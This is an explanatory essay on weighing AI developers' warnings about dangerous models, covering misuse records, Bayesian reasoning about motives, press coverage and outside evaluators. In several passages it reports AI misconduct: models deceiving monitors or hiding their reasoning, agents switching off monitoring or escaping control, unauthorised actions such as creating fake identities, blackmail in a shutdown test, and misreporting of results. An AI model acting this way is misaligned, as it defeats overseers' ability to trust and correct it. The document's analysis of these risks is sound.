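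Many of the entries also have little to do with the ability to hack software, such as romance scams and video calls with faked faces, which attackers could carry out with tools that existed well before Mythos Preview. A reader testing a claim about exploits should remove such cases, then look for those that name the model. The database names a model in 119 of the 289 cases.

### What a developer sees in its own logs

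A developer that hosts its model can see misuse that outsiders would miss, because the attacker's requests pass through its servers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account for risk, and the share with a medium or higher score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second.

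Harm may not have risen by the same amount. The score adds up points for the user's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score well above zero without any known victim. Guru and colleagues chose this method because they wanted to catch dangerous users before an attack. They write that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, and that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

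The analysis covers 832 accounts, chosen from a larger number of banned ones because they had left enough detail to study. It concludes that more attackers are using AI, but a rising share of risky accounts within a selected group cannot show that the total is growing. To judge that, readers would need the number of all banned accounts and some idea of how many Anthropic missed.

The study is more useful for showing what attackers wanted from the model. They sought help preparing tools in 69 per cent of the accounts, and help moving through a network they had already entered in only 6.5 per cent. An evaluation of complete autonomous attacks would have covered a small part of the misuse in that period, though perhaps the most dangerous part.

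Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, some of which did serious harm. Criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations. In most of the hacking cases, the model carried out or coordinated much of the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

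Anthropic says it chose these cases as its most notable and that they are not typical, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common such attacks are. It also tried to judge how much AI had increased the attackers' speed and reach, but had no comparable group of attackers working without AI. Criminals stole data and demanded ransoms long before they had language models. The cases are strong evidence that attackers will use a capable model, but they provide much weaker evidence of how many attacks would have failed without one.

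The attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which Anthropic sells to the public. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. This could mean that the safeguards and restrictions worked, that attackers were satisfied with easier options, or that Anthropic failed to notice. Anthropic also can't see what attackers do with other companies' models or with models they run on their own computers, so someone whose account it closes can continue elsewhere without appearing in its records.

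### Three claims that did not hold up unchanged

Anthropic reported the best-known case of AI misuse before 2026. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company called GTG-1002, used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic said the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

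Some security specialists objected. One, Michal Wozniak, called it "fancy automation, nothing else", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign*. Anthropic had also not published technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other companies could have used to look for the same group. Its later report on the Russian-speaking group did include indicators.

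Much of the dispute depends on what the 80 to 90 per cent measures. It covers the work done during the attacks, but not building the system that ran them. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called building the system the hardest part and "human intensive", as Lawfare reported. He thought that once it was built, one person could do the work of about ten. This is consistent with Anthropic's percentage, because if people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations. In the marginal-risk formula, this would mainly increase the number of attempts. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

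Reports that confuse attempted intrusions with successful ones can greatly exaggerate the harm. GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, but CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* summarised the claim as a breach of at least 30. Coverage of the FBI's ARTEX alert shows a similar confusion. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that one attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) described attempted sign-ins.

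Figures can also change as they spread. A news item on the website of the legal publisher LexisNexis put the speed of the espionage attack at thousands of requests per second. According to the current version of Anthropic's own post, the AI made thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second". A striking number is therefore worth checking against the latest version of the original source.

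The evidence partly supports Anthropic's account. Its description of the attempted espionage and the heavy use of Claude is plausible and detailed, and later reports by Google and Anthropic describe other attackers who work in a similar way. Only Anthropic has the logs behind its claim about exactly how autonomously Claude acted.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known ransomware powered by AI. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. ESET said that the program looked like a proof of concept and that it had seen no attacks with it, but many headlines left this out. PromptLock was a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files. It was evidence that such software could be built, but not that criminals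 were using it. Readers of similar reports can check whether anyone has identified a victim and whether investigators found the program on a victim's computer.

The third claim came from a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security. It attributed about 80 per cent of some 2,800 ransomware attacks to attackers who used AI. Security experts, including Kevin Beaumont, disputed this figure, and MIT Sloan withdrew the paper. A criminal group that has used AI for something may not have used it in every attack, so a reader should ask how the researchers established that AI was used in each attack they counted.

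A comparison with other records would also have raised doubts. Eighty per cent of 2,800 is more than 2,200 attacks, whereas *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 32 cases of any kind for 2023 and 2024 combined. Such databases miss many cases, but a paper that reports about 70 times as many needs to include the source of its extra evidence.

### When the absence of recorded harm counts

Sceptics often point out that a predicted wave of misuse has not arrived. This counts against a danger claim if the harm should have happened by now, if somebody would have seen it, and if attackers could actually get the model. To see how much each condition matters, suppose a reader initially gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true and assumes that no case will be recorded if it is false.

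| Situation | Chance of harm by now if the claim is true | Chance that harm would reach the record | Reader's belief in the claim after no recorded case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access, good monitoring | 90% | 90% | 16% |
| Public access, poor monitoring | 90% | 20% | 45% |
| Restricted access, good monitoring | 10% | 90% | 48% |

In the first row, if the claim is true, the chance of a recorded case is 0.9 times 0.9, or 81 per cent. The record would therefore be empty 19 per cent of the time if the claim is true, and always if it is false. A reader who started at 50 per cent should lower their belief in the claim to 19 divided by 119, or 16 per cent, on finding an empty record. In the other two rows, an empty record is likely whether or not the claim is true, so the reader learns very little from it.

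The absence of known attacks with Mythos Preview belongs in the last row, because Anthropic chose who could use it. The absence of known attacks with Fable 5 is somewhat more informative, because the public could use that model. But Anthropic's September report relies on the company's own monitoring and covers less than three months of Fable 5's availability, which was interrupted soon after launch. The absence of observed harm from GPT-2 is more informative still, because OpenAI eventually published the full model and years have passed since then.

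Records of misuse are least useful for judging warnings about rare disasters. If a model raised the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the risk would triple, but there would still be a 97 per cent chance of no attack in a given year. Several years without an attack would barely count against the warning, so the evidence would have to come mainly from tests of what people can do with the model. Records are more useful for frequent crimes, such as online fraud or break-ins at small firms. If a model was supposed to cause a thousand more of these crimes within a year, and the usual records show no change after two years, the warning was probably wrong.

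## How much the speaker's motives should count

In the first months after a warning, readers have few outside tests and almost no records of misuse, so they depend mainly on what the developer says. Many critics give those statements little weight because they see danger claims as marketing. A company's motives do affect how strong its warning is as evidence, and a simple calculation can help readers decide how much to discount it.

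### The argument that danger claims are marketing

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times. The full argument has four premises: a dangerous model must be powerful, powerful models attract customers, warnings lead to rules that burden the company's rivals, and only the company has the evidence.

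A model that can break into computers can also find the flaws in a customer's own software, so a warning about its hacking ability also describes what the product can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this point about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then offers selected customers a bomb shelter for $100 million. He also granted that some of the safety concerns were real.

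But some dangers make a product less attractive. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames. He meant to mock the AI companies, but his example also shows a limit of the marketing argument. Nobody buys a truck because it might catch fire, and few people want an assistant that lies about its work. The first premise therefore fits claims about misuse better than claims about a model's own conduct.

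Anthropic had products, and possibly shares, to sell in April. Its revenue had tripled to $30 billion that year, and it was considering a stock market launch that could value it at nearly $800 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). But the growth came from its coding tools, so it doesn't show that the warning increased sales. Olson suggests how a warning might help, citing studies, some from the 1940s, which found that people trust an argument more when the speaker admits its weaknesses.

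The third premise concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a small one, so a rule that applies equally to both can still give the large one an advantage.

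Critics disagree about how the warnings affect regulation. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that talk of danger helps keep regulators away, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's charge. Bode combines the two in *Selling You The End Of The World*, arguing that executives want rules they can write themselves and that put smaller and foreign competitors at a disadvantage. Readers can test this charge by looking at which rules a company supports and whom those rules would burden. If critics count both more and less regulation as proof of the strategy, no evidence could refute their claim.

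The fourth premise is the strongest. AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, so they often warn about progress that outsiders can't observe. They can also choose what to reveal. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and human interventions that had helped produce it. Olson acknowledged that without access to Mythos Preview it was hard to tell how far Anthropic was scaremongering. Secrecy makes it easier to exaggerate, but outsiders would also struggle to check a true warning about an unreleased model.

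### What warnings cost the companies

An article in the newsletter Big Technology replies that warnings are terrible marketing if they halt the industry's growth. The article concerns AI company staff who fear that AI could kill everyone. Politicians had used these fears to call for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. This is a good reason to doubt that the companies planned the warnings as marketing, though a company could seek publicity and misjudge the reaction.

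Opponents use the companies' words against them. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had already endorsed calls for a slowdown, and Uthmeier said that if Altman meant it, "he can join our ask to the court", according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

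Some observers defend the companies' sincerity. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were genuinely worried but thought the company still benefited from how it framed the problem. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

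### What a self-interested warning is worth

We can account for a speaker's motive using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief based on new evidence. Under this rule, the strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more often a company would issue it if it were true than if it were false. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, so a reader who knows nothing else should give each a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that developers issue warnings for 90 per cent of the dangerous models and, because warnings are good publicity, for 60 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes 180 true warnings and 480 false ones, so a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to 27 per cent (180 out of 660).

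Now suppose independent testers examine all 660 models. Their test is positive for 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, which gives 144 correct alarms and 48 false ones. A positive test raises the chance that a model is dangerous to 144 out of 192, or 75 per cent, and a negative test lowers it to about 8 per cent.

The next table changes only how often developers warn about harmless models.

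| Harmless models that developers warn about | Chance of danger after a warning | After a warning and a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 67% |
| 60% | 27% | 75% |
| 30% | 43% | 86% |
| 10% | 69% | 95% |

The top row assumes the strongest form of the marketing argument, in which developers warn just as often whether or not the model is dangerous. A warning then carries no information, and the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 20 per cent. The estimate should fall only if developers warn about harmless models more often than about dangerous ones. Critics who treat a company's motive as proof that its model is harmless are assuming this, usually without defending it.

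The calculation also assumes that the testers' mistakes have nothing to do with the company's. If the company picks the testers or supplies the examples, they may repeat its errors. If their test is positive for 40 per cent of the harmless models instead of 10, a warning followed by a positive test means only a 43 per cent chance that the model is dangerous.

### Everyone else's motives

Critics who examine a developer's interests should examine those of the other speakers too, including their own.

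| Speaker | Possible reason to exaggerate the danger | Possible reason to play it down |
|---|---|---|
| Competing developer | To make a rival look reckless | To deny that a rival is ahead |
| Security vendor | To sell protection | To show that its own product is just as good |
| Government | To gain control over who uses the technology | To protect growth and tax revenue |
| Departing employee | To build a new career as a critic | To avoid legal trouble and retaliation |
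| Sceptical investor or commentator | To profit from a competitor of the company | To protect investments from regulation |

Sacks, who complained that regulation hurt start-ups, had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Altman was talking about OpenAI's main competitor. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability, while Anthropic argued that its most capable models did not need a pause if developers followed certain safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip". Anyone who dismissed Anthropic's warning as fear-based marketing should have been equally suspicious of OpenAI's.

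AISLE and VulnCheck also had products to sell, but both published enough detail for others to check their criticisms of Anthropic, so their motives matter less than they would for an unsupported claim.

A government that decides who may use a model gains power when people believe the model is dangerous. In June, investors and executives complained to Axios about case-by-case decisions on access and asked for clear rules (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). One of them, Mark Pincus, had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he also stood to gain from easier releases.

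Departing employees can benefit from giving a warning. *Big Technology* mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that campaign against AI, but adds that these rewards do not invalidate what the employees say. Speaking out can also be risky. In 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees said the company had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Several current employees backed the group's open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). A resignation may also have little to do with danger. Axios (2026) reported in February that one Anthropic researcher was leaving partly to write poetry.

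### Cheap statements and costly signals

Warning of danger in an essay or interview costs a company little, whether or not the warning is true. A costly signal is an action that would be expensive to take if the claim behind it were false. Suppose a company can earn $500 million by selling a model, or gain publicity worth $100 million by withholding it as too dangerous. If the model is dangerous, selling it will also lead to $600 million in lawsuits and other losses. Withholding the model is a costly signal because, if the model were safe, the company would be $400 million worse off than if it had sold it.

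| Decision | Result if the model is dangerous | Result if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100 million loss | $500 million gain |
| Withhold | $100 million gain | $100 million gain |

Withholding the model leaves this company better off only if the model is dangerous, so withholding is good evidence of danger. If the publicity were worth $600 million, the company would withhold the model whether or not it was dangerous, and outsiders would learn nothing about the danger from its decision. The same would be true if the company had so few computers to spare that it could sell only $50 million worth of access.

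The investor Marc Andreessen raised this last possibility about Mythos Preview, questioning whether Anthropic had withheld the model for security reasons or because the company lacked the computing power for a general release. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had suffered frequent outages and limited customers' use at peak times. The launch of Fable 5 about two months later fits either explanation, since by then Anthropic might have had better safeguards or more computing power.

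If Anthropic did have enough computing power to release the model, it probably lost a lot of money by delaying. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic researcher Logan Graham expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months. A two-month delay would have used up between a ninth and a third of that lead, though Anthropic could still supply selected organisations in the meantime. The decision is better evidence than an essay would have been, but the shortage of computing power and the publicity weaken it.

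A company gives up little by withholding a model it never planned to sell. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work. The company told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). To count a decision to withhold a model as a costly signal, a reader needs evidence that the company had a finished product, customers for it and a planned launch.

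OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

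These are faults in the model's own conduct, so shelving it would not support a claim about misuse, even if the decision cost OpenAI a great deal. OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to shelve it. A model that misreports its work is a poor product, and the company had others to sell. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before and said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It kept the underlying model for further training, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

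OpenAI was under legal and political pressure too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* pointed to the Florida case and a Senate hearing on rogue AI due that week. But the announcement came at an awkward time to admit a failure, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and the same day Anthropic launched a competing model. Because the admission hardly flatters the product, it is believable that the model did badly in OpenAI's tests, but the admission is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the model would have been.

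The staff warnings that Axios reported in November are harder to explain as company marketing. More than two dozen people described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that some of the insiders wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. After the Axios report appeared, Democratic politicians called for more oversight of the companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their launch price before trading opened that day. The Axios report may not have caused the fall.

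One proposal under discussion is for the companies to limit their most advanced systems to business, scientific and mathematical uses, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. This proposal could have a commercial motive, because business customers can pay high prices. But a halt to training would hurt the companies, so that motive can't explain why some employees wanted a halt.

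The employees' anonymity rules out some motives, such as a book deal, but it also makes their warning weaker evidence, because they risk less than someone who resigns in public. Two dozen employees also don't amount to two dozen independent tests, because many of them may have seen the same results or heard the same rumours. In the earlier example, a warning was 1.5 times as likely if the model was dangerous as if it wasn't. A reader who treated 24 such warnings as independent would multiply the odds of danger by almost 17,000 and end up more than 99.9 per cent certain.

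Outside evidence for the employees' fears deserves more weight than the number of people who share them. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). This supports the claim that models can go beyond their instructions, but it does not show that the newest internal models are impossible to control.

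### When a company understates the danger

A company also has reasons to play down a danger, especially if it would be to blame. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about how safely it was doing so. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations.

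Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint contrasts OpenAI's safety promises with models that, in Bonta's words, "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors. Bonta's office says OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and answered the office's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

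OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Other companies' failures would not excuse any misleading statements by OpenAI, but the published reports are evidence that it did not hide the whole affair. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that OpenAI and other developers had often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

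A company can emphasize the power of AI while minimizing its own mistakes. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what highly capable agents can do without proper safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the "science fiction" account and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Both accounts could be true. When a company describes an accident as a sign of how capable AI has become, readers should also ask what the company could have done to prevent it.

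Bonta's complaint presents one side of a case, and as an elected official he may gain support by suing an unpopular industry. But California has a financial reason to protect that industry. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

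Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so an order to change its practices could matter far more to OpenAI.

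In the lawsuit, Bonta used OpenAI's own publications as evidence, including its disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. This supports the reply that companies suffer for being candid, but it also gives every developer a reason to say less in future.

Readers should therefore discount reassurance as well as warnings. Suppose developers call 95 per cent of their harmless models safe, and 70 per cent of their dangerous ones. A reader who thinks a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous should lower that only to about 16 per cent when its developer calls it safe. If the California case goes to trial, OpenAI may have to produce internal records that would let outsiders compare what it knew with what it told the public.

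## What journalists and outside researchers can check

Few people can test a withheld model or read a developer's records, so most rely on journalists and outside researchers to check a danger claim. The public usually first sees the claim in a headline, which may be stronger than anything the company wrote.

### How a claim changes on its way to the reader

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not release the full GPT-2 model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It called the decision an experiment and released a much smaller model instead. The Guardian's headline was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". Wired's was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". The Guardian turned a concern about what people might do into a statement about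 the model, but it kept the "may" and attributed the claim to the creators. Wired dropped both and presented the company's concern as fact.

Within days, critics accused OpenAI of seeking hype. Lowe (2019) discussed the accusation in *OpenAI's GPT-2* and disclosed that he had been an intern at OpenAI. A fair test of the accusation would use OpenAI's own wording rather than the headlines, which OpenAI did not write.

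Anthropic's April 2026 announcement was bolder than OpenAI's earlier one, but it was still a claim about finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios kept to that subject in its headline, "Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks", but presented the risk as a fact. Other writers went much further. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* quotes a New York Times column in which Thomas Friedman put aside the war with Iran to announce "a stunning advance in artificial intelligence" with geopolitical implications as profound as the war's.

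Sceptics' caveats also get lost in headlines and retellings. The security expert Bruce Schneier said in an interview that the evidence "right now" was that Mythos Preview "might not be" a step change, but his website carries the interview under the title *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, which sounds like a final verdict. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, felt that "we were played", but he said that open-weight models could do a fair amount of the same work "in a simplified preparation". Repeating his conclusion without that qualifier changes the claim.

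Headlines also tend to leave out the conditions of a test. Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 led to headlines that the model "resorted to blackmail". Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* explained that the testers had invented a company and designed the scenario to force the model to choose between blackmail and shutdown. The article also raised the concern that the backlash would teach other developers to publish less. In April, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

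The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. All three repeatedly presented AI's impact as unavoidable, though uncertain in direction. Such coverage can obscure the fact that somebody decides whether to release a model. Nieman Lab summarised Canadian research that found "very few critical voices" on AI in the established media. These studies predate the danger claims of 2026, so they can't show how newspapers handled Mythos Preview.

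### What a reporter can do before publication

In *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) list mistakes that recur in stories about AI. They write on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that they analysed more than 50 stories from five publications after noticing that many articles misled readers in similar ways, so the list is weak evidence of how often stories make these mistakes. A 2021 Financial Times article on software that supervises exams remotely, for example, quoted almost nobody but the product's creators. The pitfalls most relevant to claims that a model is too dangerous to release are repeating a company's publicity, playing down limitations, and giving performance figures without caveats.

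The checklist's warning against describing AI systems as acting without human supervision needs adjusting for 2026, because that description is now sometimes accurate. Google has documented an attacker's system that launched exploits without anyone's approval. Reporters can state which steps people carried out and which the model did.

The table sets out a procedure for reporting a danger claim, and what each step would have turned up for Mythos Preview in April.

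| Step | Result in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Read the company's own technical document | More than 99 per cent of the findings still awaited repair, so Anthropic kept the details secret |
| Ask how many findings people have checked, and how many were wrong | Contractors had reviewed 198 reports out of thousands |
| Ask what the company compared the model with | Mainly its own previous model |
| Find an expert who has used the model, and one with no stake | The users were partners that Anthropic had chosen; few others had seen any findings |
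| State what nobody outside could check | The total, most of the severity ratings and the most advanced exploit |
| Set a date to return to the story | Anthropic published much fuller figures on 22 May |

The fourth step is the hardest because an expert who has used a withheld model got access from the company, often with conditions attached, while an expert with no ties to the company has probably never used it. A reporter may need one of each and should tell readers which is which. Maintainers who have received the model's bug reports are particularly useful because they can judge the findings without access to the model.

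Reporters often skip these steps. "Reporters tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said," the AI researcher Abeba Birhane said in comments for a journalists' guide (Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*). Garance Burke, who helped write the Associated Press's guidance on AI, suggested in a Reuters Institute interview that reporters ask basic questions, such as how well a tool performs and who makes money from it. Lack of time is part of the problem. The Columbia Journalism Review linked breathless coverage of ChatGPT in 2023 to shrinking budgets and the demand for search traffic.

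Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* followed the procedure well. It put the lack of checking in its headline. Outside firms had reviewed only about 8 per cent of the findings by May. The article also reported Echo's warning that the reviewed findings were probably unrepresentative. Echo has a stake because it sells security products, but readers can check its argument against Anthropic's account of how it chose findings for review.

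The passage that Newport quotes from Friedman's column is much worse, because it presents the advance as an established fact when hardly anyone outside Anthropic and its partners could check it. A columnist who argues that a new model matters as much as a war could be right, but readers need to know whose evidence the argument depends on. Friedman could have written that Anthropic said its model had found thousands of serious flaws, that contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports, and that nearly all the details were secret. Readers would still have been alarmed, but they would have known what to look for next.

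### What can be tested from outside

Researchers without access to the new model can still examine published flaws and fixes, count recorded attacks, and give the same task to cheaper models, as Stanislav Fort did with the FreeBSD code. These checks can show that part of an ability is already widely available, but they can't show how much more the withheld model can do.

Researchers need to use the model to set tasks that the developer did not choose, count false alarms and run trials with people. An ordinary account is enough to test the product with its safeguards, but measuring the underlying ability requires a version without them.

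Other questions can be answered only from the developer's records, such as how many attempts failed before a successful demonstration, how many harmful requests the classifiers missed, or what the company knew when it made a statement. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public sentence was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

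METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This dispute was about the speed of AI research, but a developer could likewise report that a misuse classifier met a standard without saying how narrowly.

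Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough. Dangers can arise earlier in development, as in the Hugging Face attack, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo is an evaluator, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. The point about timing also matters less for misuse, because the public gets only the finished model.

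### Who the outside checkers are

| Checker | Access | Right to publish | Source of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Models before release, under voluntary agreements | They publish selected results | Taxpayers |
| Evaluators working with a developer | Anything from one document to access like an employee's | Some need approval; others accept redactions | The developer, donors or their own funds |
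| Academics | Public and open-weight models, sometimes special access | Usually free, unless special access comes with conditions | Universities and grants, sometimes from industry |
| Independent bug-finders | Software, public models and published records | Free, though they normally wait for a repair | Employers, customers or nobody |

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can test models before release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes their first joint test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The model completed 90 per cent of non-expert-level hacking tasks and 36 per cent of apprentice-level ones. The institutes were also willing to report an unflattering result, that testers had got past the model's safeguards and obtained "answers that should have been prevented".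 But the American institute had obtained the model under a voluntary agreement, which a developer can decline to renew.

Evaluators who work with developers often see more, but their independence is harder to judge. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

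An evaluator's right to publish may matter more than who pays them. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews, of which 50 are critical, and the companies approve all the favourable ones but only 20 of the critical ones. The public sees 70 reviews, of which only 29 per cent are critical. This record is misleading even if every published review is honest. Allowing evaluators to at least announce that a company blocked a review would remove much of this bias.

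Academics and bug-finders usually don't need approval, but they depend on what is already public. They can contribute less on biology, because testing a claim about bioweapons takes a laboratory, volunteers and months of work, as well as access to the model.

### When the developer keeps the model

When a developer withholds a model as too dangerous, outsiders lose the best way to check that claim, which is to test the model. The secrecy itself doesn't show whether the claim is true, because wide testing would spread the danger if it is true and embarrass the company if it is exaggerated. Three remedies would help, but each covers only part of the problem.

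Early access for evaluators deals with the problem most directly. A few trusted testers can measure what the model does without making it available to attackers, as the UK institute did with Mythos Preview. Testers also need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. The article discloses that Mother Jones has its own conflict of interest, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

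Legal protection would help people who test models without an invitation. Someone who tries to get past a model's safeguards may lose their account for breaking the developer's terms of use, or may fear a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to punish researchers who do this in good faith. Such a promise would make it easier to check whether the safeguards on a public model such as Fable 5 work, but it wouldn't help with a model that outsiders can't reach.

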